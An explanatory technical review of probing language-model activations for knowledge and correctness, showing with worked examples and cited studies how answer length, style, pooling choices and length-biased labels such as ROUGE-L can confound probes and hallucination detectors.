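# Knowledge, length and style in the activations of generated text: how they are confused and how they are told apart

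## What it means to read knowledge from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have tried to use these to find out what a model knows, such as whether it has a given fact or whether the answer it has just written is true. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, and probes often do well at this. But activations over an answer also vary with its length, wording and layout, and right answers tend to differ from wrong ones in these ways too. A probe that tells right answers from wrong ones may therefore be relying on the model's knowledge, on these features of the text, or on both, and its score alone does not show which.

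### From a question to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector, or list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the activation, which many papers call the hidden state. Kazei (2026), in the single-author preprint *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, works mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with about 1.7 billion parameters, 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Counting the input to the first layer, each token has 29 vectors, or about 59,000 numbers.

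Each layer adds to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h').$$

The attention term, Attn, brings in a weighted sum of information from other tokens. The MLP term (a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. Because each layer adds to a running total, information that entered early can persist to the end, and one vector can hold many kinds of information.

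In the models discussed here, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The model first processes the query tokens (the question and any instructions around it) in a single pass. It then uses the vector at the last query token to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step, producing the response tokens one at a time. The activations at the query tokens are therefore the same whatever answer follows. They may contain a forecast of the answer, but they cannot contain a trace of its actual words. The activations at each response token depend on the query and on the answer up to that point.

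In teacher forcing, a researcher records a model's activations by running a finished text through it instead of having it generate one. The model has no separate record of who wrote the text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their models could not distinguish tokens they had written from tokens that someone else had supplied. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) applies teacher forcing to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using each model's own answers. It runs the prompt and answer through the model together in one pass and takes the vectors at the last prompt token and the last answer token. Other studies average the vectors over all the response tokens. Both ways of reducing many vectors to one are called pooling.

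### Training a probe

To test whether activations carry information about a property, such as whether an answer is correct, researchers collect many activations, label each one, and train a probe to predict the labels. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the activation vector $h$ by learned weights $W$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the result into a prediction, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers then score the probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

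Alain and Bengio introduced the term "linear probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the idea itself to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Barez and colleagues recount that early probing studies looked for sentence length, among other properties.

A high score means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it, or even that the probe has found that property rather than a correlated one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually relies on word frequency. One standard safeguard is the control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. This exposes a probe flexible enough to fit anything,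 but not one that relies on length. Length has no link to the random labels, so that probe would still score very well after the subtraction.

### Four answers to one question

Kazei's test questions include one about who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Rod Steiger won, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names another actor. Here are four possible answers with scores from a probe for correctness, all made up for illustration.

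| Answer | Text | Words | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct | Rod Steiger. | 2 | 0.9 |
| Long correct | The Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony went to Rod Steiger, who played a police chief in *In the Heat of the Night*. | 26 | 0.4 |
| Short wrong | Paul Newman. | 2 | 0.6 |
| Long hedged wrong | I am not completely certain, but I believe that the award that year may have gone to Paul Newman, who was nominated for *Cool Hand Luke*. | 26 | 0.1 |

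Most studies in this area score probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Two correct and two wrong answers make four pairs. The short correct answer, at 0.9, scores higher than both wrong ones. The long correct answer, at 0.4, scores higher than the hedged one but lower than "Paul Newman". Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

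If we replace the probe with a rule that prefers the answer with fewer words, the rule ranks one pair correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on two, so it scores 0.5. Length doesn't help here because the four answers were designed to balance it. Answers that a model writes on its own are rarely so balanced in length.

Two papers made this kind of probing prominent. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without any labels. They trained it to give "yes" and "no" answers to the same question probabilities that sum to one, and to make one probability clearly higher, since it could otherwise give 0.5 to both every time. The probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier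 on labelled true and false sentences and reported average accuracies of 71 to 83 percent with two models of about 7 billion parameters.

More recently, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) found in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that adding hidden states to good signals from the output raised AUROC by only about 0.004 in open-ended tasks and 0.039 in multiple-choice ones.

### Five things a probe might pick up

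The required knowledge is whatever a correct answer depends on, however it is worded. For the Oscar question, it is the identity of the 1968 winner. Both the required knowledge and whether the model has it are the same for all four answers, so neither can explain by itself why a probe scores "Rod Steiger" above "Paul Newman". But both can explain much of the difference in scores when a study pools answers to thousands of questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can then succeed by recognizing hard questions.

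The correctness of this particular answer divides the four into two groups of two. Correctness is a relation between the text and the world, and a model may not compute it anywhere.

Self-judgement is what the model outputs when someone asks it separately whether the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues measure it as P(True), the probability that the model assigns to a proposed answer being true. A wrong answer can get a high P(True). In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave a P(True) of 0.98 to both "Volvo Buses", which is correct, and "BMW Group", which is wrong (BMW makes an engine called the B58).

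Finally, surface features are length, tone, format, choice of words, and anything else about the text other than what it claims. In the table, length groups the answers differently from correctness, putting the short ones together and the long ones together, and the hedge sets one answer apart from the rest. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also counts the probabilities of the sampled tokens as surface features, because one can get them without looking at hidden states. There is little doubt that the activations reflect surface features. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), for example, features drawn from the activations of very short and very long responses form two separate clusters.

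### Which knowledge a query calls for, and whether the model has it

Discussions of what a model "knows" often merge two of these variables: which knowledge a query calls for and whether the model has it. The first depends on the query and is the same for every model, while the second depends on what the model learned in training. A model could represent that a question is about film awards in the 1960s without having learned any of the winners.

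The kind of question can be mistaken for whether the model knows the answer, because some kinds are harder than others. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47.3 percent of Kazei's questions about events before its training data ended, and 19.5 percent of those about later events. Nearly all of the later questions name a year, so a probe could predict correctness fairly well from the year in the question without detecting whether the model knows the fact. Kazei added obscure older questions, including the Oscar question, to weaken that link.

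Kadavath and colleagues met the same difficulty with larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters. They trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, but acknowledged that the models might instead be learning how hard questions are in general. As a partial check, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. These models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's, which general difficulty cannot explain. The predictions therefore seem to depend partly on the particular model, but general difficulty could still account for much of their accuracy.

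Gekhman and colleagues collect many candidate answers to one question, pair each correct candidate with each wrong one, and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. This is close to an AUROC within a single question. The Volvo question had two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of writing it ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five correctly, and a linear probe on the activations ranked all eight correctly. Yet the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so by this definition a model can know a fact and still answer wrongly.

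A ranking within one question is better evidence of possession than a verdict on single answers, since a model may carry a sign that "Paul Newman" is doubtful without having Steiger's name to put in its place. The candidates are also mostly short names, which leaves little room for length or hedging. It does not shut out surface features altogether. In the Volvo case both correct candidates repeat a word from the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a preference for repeated words would also get eight out of eight. (The study's conclusion rests on some 1,700 questions, not on this one.)

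A model can also have learned something relevant but false. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that often appears near his name in training text. With Llama-3-8B, existing detection methods reached an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on such errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that did not rely on a learned association with the subject. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored, true or not.

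### Confound and mediator

Length can enter the picture along two different routes:

- missing knowledge → longer, more hedged answer → activations at the response tokens
- prompt format → longer answer → activations at the response tokens

Missing knowledge also makes a wrong answer more likely, and it may change the activations directly rather than through the wording. People usually mean this direct effect when they say that a probe reads knowledge.

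On the first route, length is a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) tests the idea that models, like people, grow wordy when they are unsure, by splitting answers by length and measuring the models' uncertainty in each group. On the second route, length changes for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The instruction "Explain your answer in detail" lengthens a reply about Rod Steiger whether or not the model has the fact. Length becomes a confound, a variable linked to both the activations and the label, when the format also correlates with the label, for example because the harder questions in a dataset happen to come with the instruction to explain. A probe can then succeed without using the information its users think it uses.

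The format of a response can strongly affect both its length and its accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), responses to mathematics problems have a median length of 5 tokens when they begin with the word "Answer", and 17.2 percent of these are correct. The paper also shows sample responses with another opening, chosen as typical, which are correct and run from 600 to 2,600 tokens. Length and accuracy change together here because a model that answers at once has no chance to work the problem out.

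Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are short and correct, 10 long and correct, 10 short and wrong, and 40 long and wrong. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. A rule that scores short answers higher ranks the correct answer first in 1,600 pairs, ranks the wrong one first in 100, and ties on 800. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.80. A probe that detected only length would also get 0.80, whether the long answers came from missing knowledge or from an instruction attached to the hard questions.

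Giving every question the same instruction would help separate the two explanations. If the instruction caused the pattern, the link between length and correctness should disappear. If missing knowledge caused it, some of the link should remain, as long as the instruction lets the model vary the length of its answers. The same uncertainty affects any later correction for length. Comparing only answers of equal length is right if length is a confound, but if length is a mediator, it removes part of the effect of not knowing. Someone who only wants to detect wrong answers may be satisfied with a signal that depends on length as a mediator, though it could stop working when a user asks for two-word replies.

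## Why the activations of a response carry its length and style

Length, tone, format and word choice can mislead a probe only if the activations carry information about them. They probably do, because predicting the next token requires this kind of information, and pooling across tokens can add traces of length that were not in any single token's activations.

### What an activation at a response token is for

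Pretraining adjusts a language model to put high probability on the token that actually comes next. The activations at a response token are steps in computing that probability, so they tend to contain whatever information helps predict the next token.

In the long correct answer about the 1968 Oscar, the token after "went to Rod" depends partly on the current word, because "Steiger" often follows "Rod" and rarely follows "the". The next token also depends on the format. After a full stop, a line break and a new bullet are likely in a bulleted list, while a new sentence is likely in a paragraph. Position matters too, because the model ends a response by producing a special end token. If the user asked for a short paragraph, that token is much more likely after 80 words than after 5. Earlier wording also has an effect, so a reply that opens with "I am not completely certain" makes words like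 "may" and "possibly" more likely later.

There is also some reason to expect activations to carry information about text further ahead. The model uses the activations at earlier tokens, through attention, when it processes later ones, so training adjusts the earlier activations to improve the later predictions as well. Computing early how a sentence or a list will continue can therefore help the model, and it may even encode roughly how long its response will be before starting it. This argument doesn't establish how far ahead the information reaches.

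Response activations would carry style even if it were useless for prediction, because the model computes each one from all the text before it. Two answers that both end in "Steiger." have different activations at the full stop if only one of them has twenty words of explanation before the name.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied parts of this process in OPT, an older family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The vector for a token starts out representing that token and its position, and over the layers it comes to represent what may come next. In the largest model they found 5,351 neurons (single units of the small network inside each layer) that each respond to only a handful of tokens, such as variants of "school". Over 80 percent of the token-detecting neurons push the vector away from the tokens that trigger them.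 An activation therefore does not necessarily carry the current word, because the model takes the word as input but partly erases it on the way to the prediction.

Some other OPT neurons respond to position almost regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of them together cover every position the model can handle. When several answers follow the same prompt, the position of an answer's last token determines its length, so a probe that can detect position can also detect length. The larger OPT models encode position less explicitly. OPT adds a position vector to its input, whereas most current open models introduce position through attention, so they may not have neurons that encode position this clearly.

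### What pooling does to knowledge and style

Suppose that the model gives two answers, one of 12 tokens and one of 120, and that its knowledge of the winner shows up at only three tokens in each, perhaps those of Steiger's name. Those three tokens have a knowledge component of 1, and all other tokens have 0. Every token also has a style component of 0.2.

| Pooling | Knowledge, 12 tokens | Knowledge, 120 tokens | Style, 12 tokens | Style, 120 tokens |
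|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Averaging divides the three units of knowledge by the number of tokens, so the knowledge component is ten times smaller in the longer answer. The style component stays the same because every token contributes to it. A probe that detected only knowledge would therefore score the short answer ten times higher than the long one, although both contain the same fact.

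Training the probe differently doesn't fix this as long as it is linear and averages. The score of a mean-pooled linear probe with weights $w$ on an answer with $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w^{\top}h_t = w^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t\Big),$$

so it makes no difference whether one averages the token scores or the vectors, and no single choice of $w$ restores the knowledge component at both lengths. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use the same formula to detect harmful requests, and they replace weighted averages with maxima so that a long prompt doesn't dilute a short harmful passage.

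The example depends on the assumption that knowledge is concentrated in a few tokens. If confidence in the answer raised the knowledge component at every token, averaging would not dilute that component.

Averaging also reduces noise. If each token adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both components, independently of the other tokens, the noise in the average is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.14 for 12 tokens and 0.046 for 120. The knowledge component falls from 1.7 times the noise in the short answer to 0.55 times in the long one, while the style component rises from 1.4 times to 4.4 times. Style is therefore easier to read from the average in longer answers, and knowledge is harder to read.

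Tokens of the same answer are not independent, which makes the knowledge component even smaller relative to the noise. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of 0.1, the noise falls only from 0.21 to 0.16, and the knowledge component of the long answer drops to about 0.15 times the noise.

Averaging activations over a response also leaves a trace of its length in the averaged vector, even if no individual token carried one. Random variation cancels more completely over 120 tokens than over 12, so the averaged vectors of long answers lie closer together and tend to have a smaller norm (the overall size of the vector). A linear probe can't make much use of this trace because the variation has no fixed direction, but a nonlinear probe could.

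Summing avoids the dilution but makes length much easier for a linear probe to detect, because any component with a nonzero average over tokens grows in proportion to their number, as the style component does in the table. The noise also grows, by a factor of about 3.2 between 12 and 120 independent tokens, while the knowledge component stays at 3. Taking the maximum keeps the knowledge component at 1, but noise is more likely to produce a high value in a longer answer. With standard normal noise, the expected maximum is about 1.6 over 12 tokens and 2.6 over 120.

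Reading only the last token involves no averaging. In the example, the last token would contain 0.2 of style and no knowledge, unless attention had carried the knowledge forward from the name. Attention may well do this, but only as far as training made it useful for prediction. The last token reliably reflects the point the answer has reached, its format and its length in words. It is also often a full stop or an end marker, where the model mainly has to predict whether anything else follows.

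### Scores built from the spread of the tokens

Instead of pooling an answer's token vectors, one can score the answer by how they spread out. The score usually uses their covariance matrix, which records how their entries vary together across tokens. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix give the variance along a set of perpendicular directions. The number of tokens limits how many eigenvalues can be above zero. If "Rod Steiger." takes four tokens, their vectors can vary along at most three directions around their mean, however many directions the model uses in general.

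A common summary is the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which roughly counts the directions with substantial variance. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the usual estimate is too low for small samples. It approximately follows

$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\text{true value}},$$

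where $P$ is the number of samples (here, tokens) and $Q$ the number of units (here, the numbers in each vector). If the true value is 50 and each vector has 2,048 numbers, the formula gives an estimate of 9.6 for 12 tokens and 34.7 for 120. So the longer answer looks more than three times as varied with no difference in the underlying activations.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a large sample of independent draws, and 12 consecutive tokens of one sentence are a small sample and depend on each other. Chun and colleagues also derive a corrected estimate, but it assumes independent sampling too, so applying it to tokens wouldn't necessarily remove the effect of length.

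A few extreme tokens can also distort such scores. Transformers produce "massive activations", which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and found that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of the text, as anyone who reads only response tokens already does, cut that share from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7 percent even without that token, so a covariance score for that model could depend mostly on whether an answer contains one of the extreme tokens.

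### Length and style in trained models

These arguments make it likely that the activations carry length and style, but they don't show how strongly or in which layers. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* uses sparse autoencoders to examine which layers carry them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for something recognizable.

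The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out long reasoning before answering. It solved 500 mathematics problems, and the researchers used teacher forcing to record the vector at the break after each reasoning step. They then compared the features most active in responses of under 1,000 tokens with those most active in responses of over 8,000 tokens. The two sets overlapped a good deal in early layers but separated in middle and late layers, most clearly just before the output. The short-response features were packed together, while the long-response features were more scattered.

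These features may not represent length. A step 6,000 tokens into a response can only come from the long group, so features for position would produce the same separation. So would features for difficulty, since harder problems usually take longer, or for the rechecking that fills many long responses. The paper doesn't describe matching the groups on any of these factors. Its separation scores are also normalized across layers, so they show which layers separate the groups most, but not by how much.

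Autoencoder features can also change from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features for GPT-2 had no counterpart in a second run. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting individual features. It probably matters less for the length result, because the separation appears at many layers and not just in one autoencoder.

Style is easier to isolate when all the responses answer the same prompt, because any variation in the activations must then come from the responses. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, sampled 30 answers to a single prompt and averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer's tokens. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the 30 averages varied most.

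To interpret each direction, the researchers pushed the model's activations both ways along it and had another language model name the stylistic difference between the resulting texts in one word. Separately, eight people listed the style controls they wanted for each of the 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 percent of the directions matched a control someone had listed, such as formality or sarcasm. When the same analysis was run on text embeddings of the answers (vectors that a separate model computes from the words alone), 38.4 percent of the directions matched, and the directions mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary.

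The result varied a lot by model. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3 percent of directions matched, and the leading ones mainly captured structure and formatting. These are also surface features, and are as unhelpful as sarcasm to someone trying to read knowledge from the activations. But the study can't show that style outweighs content among the 30 answers, because the labelling model was instructed to give a stylistic difference and not to name the subject matter. Mallavarapu and Gu also acknowledge that they did not control for length or formatting, so some of the directions with stylistic names may partly track length or formatting instead.

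Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to recover something more specific, namely the instructions that the model had received. They trained an interpreter, built from the same model with small added components, to take in activations from the response tokens only and write out the instructions as a list. For Qwen3.5-9B, they measured coverage, the share of the actual instructions that a judge model could find in the list, on 1,000 prompts:

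| Response tokens read, counted from the end | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.528 |
| 32 | 0.616 |
| 64 | 0.687 |
| 128 | 0.767 |

Sixteen tokens are enough to recover about half of the instructions. More instructions are recovered with more tokens, which doesn't contradict the pooling example because the interpreter receives each vector separately instead of an average. Part of the increase may also be an artefact, because the interpreter was trained on 128 tokens and not on shorter inputs.

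Much of this information is in the words themselves. GPT-5.5, given only the text of the response, reached a coverage of 0.590. It fell further behind the interpreter on prompts that specify a role, style, format or topic, with a coverage of 0.444 against 0.761. The comparison somewhat favours the interpreter, which had trained on about 280,000 examples of the task. A second test kept the response fixed but stopped its tokens from attending to the prompt, and average coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538. The response activations therefore seem to contain information taken directly from the prompt, as well as traces of the instructions found in the text already written.

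The interpreter can recover an instruction that did not shape the response. Qwen3.5-9B refused each of 1,500 harmful requests from a public test set, yet the interpreter recovered 61.5 percent of the harmful instructions from the activations of responses to that set.

### From present to used

A probe for correctness may put no weight on length and style, even if both are easy to decode from a pooled vector.

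A linear probe's weights depend largely on its training data. In the example of the 120-token answers, confident answers might have a style component of 0.2 and hedged ones −0.2. If every correct answer in the training set is confident and every wrong one is hedged, the two groups differ by 0.4 in style but only 0.025 in knowledge, assuming that wrong answers have no knowledge component. To separate the groups by one point, the probe needs a weight of either 2.5 on style or 40 on knowledge. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so the probe would put nearly all of its weight on style.

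If hedging is equally common among correct and wrong answers, style is still as decodable as before, but putting weight on it no longer helps the probe. The probe then has to rely on the faint signal from knowledge.

Studies of hallucination detectors have correlated a probe's scores with length, but this doesn't fully show what the probe uses. If only a few tokens carry the knowledge, averaging over tokens is enough to lower the scores of correct answers as they get longer, even if the probe detects only knowledge.

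## How much length alone predicts, and what is left when it is held fixed

On short factual questions, the length of an answer predicts whether it is wrong about as well as some detectors that read activations. The clearest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements by a language model). These detectors may still measure more than length. Testing this requires comparing answers of the same length or removing length from the activations, and either method can remove too little or too much.

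### Length as a detector

The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three sets of 3,610 to 4,150 questions: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. For each question, the model wrote one main answer and ten more varied ones. GPT-4o-mini compared the main answer with a reference and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. The researchers counted refusals as incorrect.

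Two of the methods score how spread out a set of activations is. Eigenscore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how much the sampled answers differ from each other inside the model. It takes one activation vector from each of $K$ answers to the same question, computes the covariance matrix of these vectors, and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log(\lambda_i+\alpha),$$

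where $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite. If all ten answers name Rod Steiger in similar words, the vectors nearly coincide and the score is low. If they name ten different actors, the score is high, which counts as a sign of hallucination.

Effective rank needs only one answer. It measures the spread of the vectors at that answer's tokens:

$$\mathrm{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

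Like the participation ratio, it roughly counts the directions with substantial variance and is always low for very short answers.

The table gives each score's correlation with length, and its average AUROC over the three question sets when the prompt included five example answers. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups.

| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
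|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of the main answer | | | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of the sampled answers | | | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of their lengths | | | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Mean length does slightly worse than Eigenscore with Llama and slightly better with Mistral. Without the example answers in the prompt, the two are nearly equal, at 0.680 and 0.686 for Llama and 0.645 and 0.656 for Mistral. These figures come from a single run, so I wouldn't rely on gaps of 0.01 or 0.02. Semantic entropy does slightly better than every length score with both models.

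Equal AUROCs don't show that two scores contain the same information, because the scores may rank different pairs correctly. The correlations are better evidence, but they have two possible explanations. Longer answers leave more room for differences in wording, so their vectors may spread out even if all ten name Steiger. Or a model that hasn't learned who won may both name different actors across its answers and write more. Eigenscore would correlate with length in both cases, but only the first would make it merely a measure of length.

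The link with length also depends on the model. Perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probabilities to its own tokens, correlates with length at 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral.

Refusals may partly explain why length predicts wrong answers. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when given example answers, which is more than a quarter of the answers that the study counted as wrong. A refusal usually takes a sentence, while a correct answer to these prompts takes a few words. Length would then be picking out answers in which the model says it doesn't know, which readers can recognize without a detector.

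### When the labels depend on length too

Many earlier evaluations didn't use a judge. They used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, allowing gaps. Its usual form is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer}+\text{words in the reference}},$$

and *The Illusion of Progress* follows earlier work in counting an answer as correct if it reaches 0.3. With "Rod Steiger" as the reference, the 26-word correct answer from the earlier example scores 4/28, or 0.14, and ROUGE-L marks it wrong. Any correct answer to this question fails once it has 12 words. Without example answers in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8 percent according to ROUGE-L and 39.0 percent according to the judge.

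The judge also makes mistakes, but fewer than ROUGE-L. On 200 answers that the researchers chose because the two methods conflicted, the judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L.

ROUGE-L labels make length look like an excellent detector. The length of Mistral's main answer had an average AUROC of 0.908 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.644 with the judge's labels. Eigenscore fell from 0.817 to 0.656 with the same change of labels.

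The researchers also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which lengthens them without adding or removing any claim. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.964 with four. "The award went to Rod Steiger" scores 0.5 in ROUGE-L, but the same sentence written twice scores 0.29 and is labelled wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence about ROUGE-based labels rather than activations, and the paper doesn't name the detector behind these figures.

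Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out why this kind of error is worse than ordinary noise. Let $g$ be a detector's uncertainty score, which should be lower for correct answers, and $A$ its true AUROC. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the answers labelled correct really are correct, and a fraction $b$ of those labelled wrong really are wrong. If one draws an answer from each group, there are four possibilities:

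- both labels are right, with probability $ab$, and the detector ranks the pair as labelled with probability $A$;
- both labels are wrong, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and it does so with probability $1-A$;
- both answers are really correct, with probability $a(1-b)$, and it does so half the time;
- both answers are really wrong, with probability $(1-a)b$, and it again does so half the time.

These probabilities hold only if the labelling errors are independent of the detector, meaning that among truly correct answers the mislabelled ones have the same distribution of scores as the rest, and likewise among truly wrong ones. Adding up the four cases and simplifying gives

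$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(a+b-1)(A-0.5).$$

With $a=b=0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The factor $a+b-1$ depends only on the labels, so as long as it is positive, every detector's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking of detectors stays the same.

This no longer holds when length affects both the labels and the score. If the labelling method wrongly marks long answers as incorrect, and the detector assigns high uncertainty to long answers, then in all four cases the detector is more likely to rank the pair as the labels do. The measured AUROC is then too high, by an amount that depends on how strongly the detector tracks length. If the detector instead assigns low uncertainty to long answers, its measured AUROC is too low.

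The effect can be large. Suppose there are 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group is short and half long, so length does not predict correctness. If the labelling method marks all the long correct answers as wrong, 50 answers are labelled correct, all of them short, and 150 are labelled wrong, 100 of them long. A rule that prefers short answers ranks the 50 labelled correct above the 100 long ones and ties them with the other 50, so its AUROC is 125/150, or 0.83. A perfect detector of correctness ranks the same 50 above the 100 answers that are really wrong and ties them with the 50 mislabelled ones. Its AUROC is therefore also 0.83, and the evaluation can't distinguish it from a rule that uses only length.

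Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Length did well as a baseline when the labels came from word overlap or from the similarity of text embeddings. It ranked last when the labels came from language-model judges, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. The methods included probes on the activations at the final answer token, and their rank among the eight changed a lot depending on the labels. Labels biased by length are a particular risk for probes, which may be trained on them as well as scored against them, and then learn to detect length.

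This seems to conflict with *The Illusion of Progress*, where mean length reached 0.71 to 0.72 even with a judge. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues told the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves little room for length to vary with knowledge. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers "as briefly as possible", so a model that knew the answer could stop after two words, while one that didn't could ramble or refuse. How well length predicts errors therefore depends partly on the instruction.

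Better labels remove only the part of the link between length and correctness that comes from labelling errors. If wrong answers really are longer, length can still improve a probe's accuracy when every label is right.

### Comparing answers of similar length

The most direct remedy is to sort answers into bands by length and compare only answers in the same band. If band $b$ contains $n_b^+$ correct and $n_b^-$ wrong answers, and the probe's AUROC within it is $A_b$, the usual summary weights each band by its number of pairs:

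$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_b n_b^+n_b^-A_b}{\sum_b n_b^+n_b^-}.$$

Doubling the earlier example, in which length alone had an AUROC of 0.80, gives 200 answers. Of the 100 known answers, 80 are short and 20 are long. Of the 100 unknown answers, 20 are short and 80 are long. A score based only on length ranks 6,400 of the 10,000 known-unknown pairs correctly and ties on 3,200. Within each length band, all the answers have the same length, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC falls to 0.50.

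Suppose a probe ranks pairs of different lengths exactly as length does, but gets 70 percent of the same-length pairs right. Its overall AUROC is (6,400 + 0.7 × 3,200)/10,000, or 0.86, and its AUROC within bands is 0.70. The 0.86 looks only slightly better than length alone, but the 0.70 shows that the probe picks up something besides length. The within-band AUROC is also less precise, because only 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs contribute to it.

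*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) applies this kind of check to a probe that detects whether a response contains claims that the supplied documents don't support. An observer model, separate from the one that wrote the response, reads the documents, question and finished response. The probe uses the average of the observer's middle-layer activations over the response tokens. With Qwen2.5 14B as the observer and 2,700 test responses from six other models, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, while length alone reached 0.664. When the researchers compared only responses within the same tenth of the length distribution, the probe still reached 0.881.

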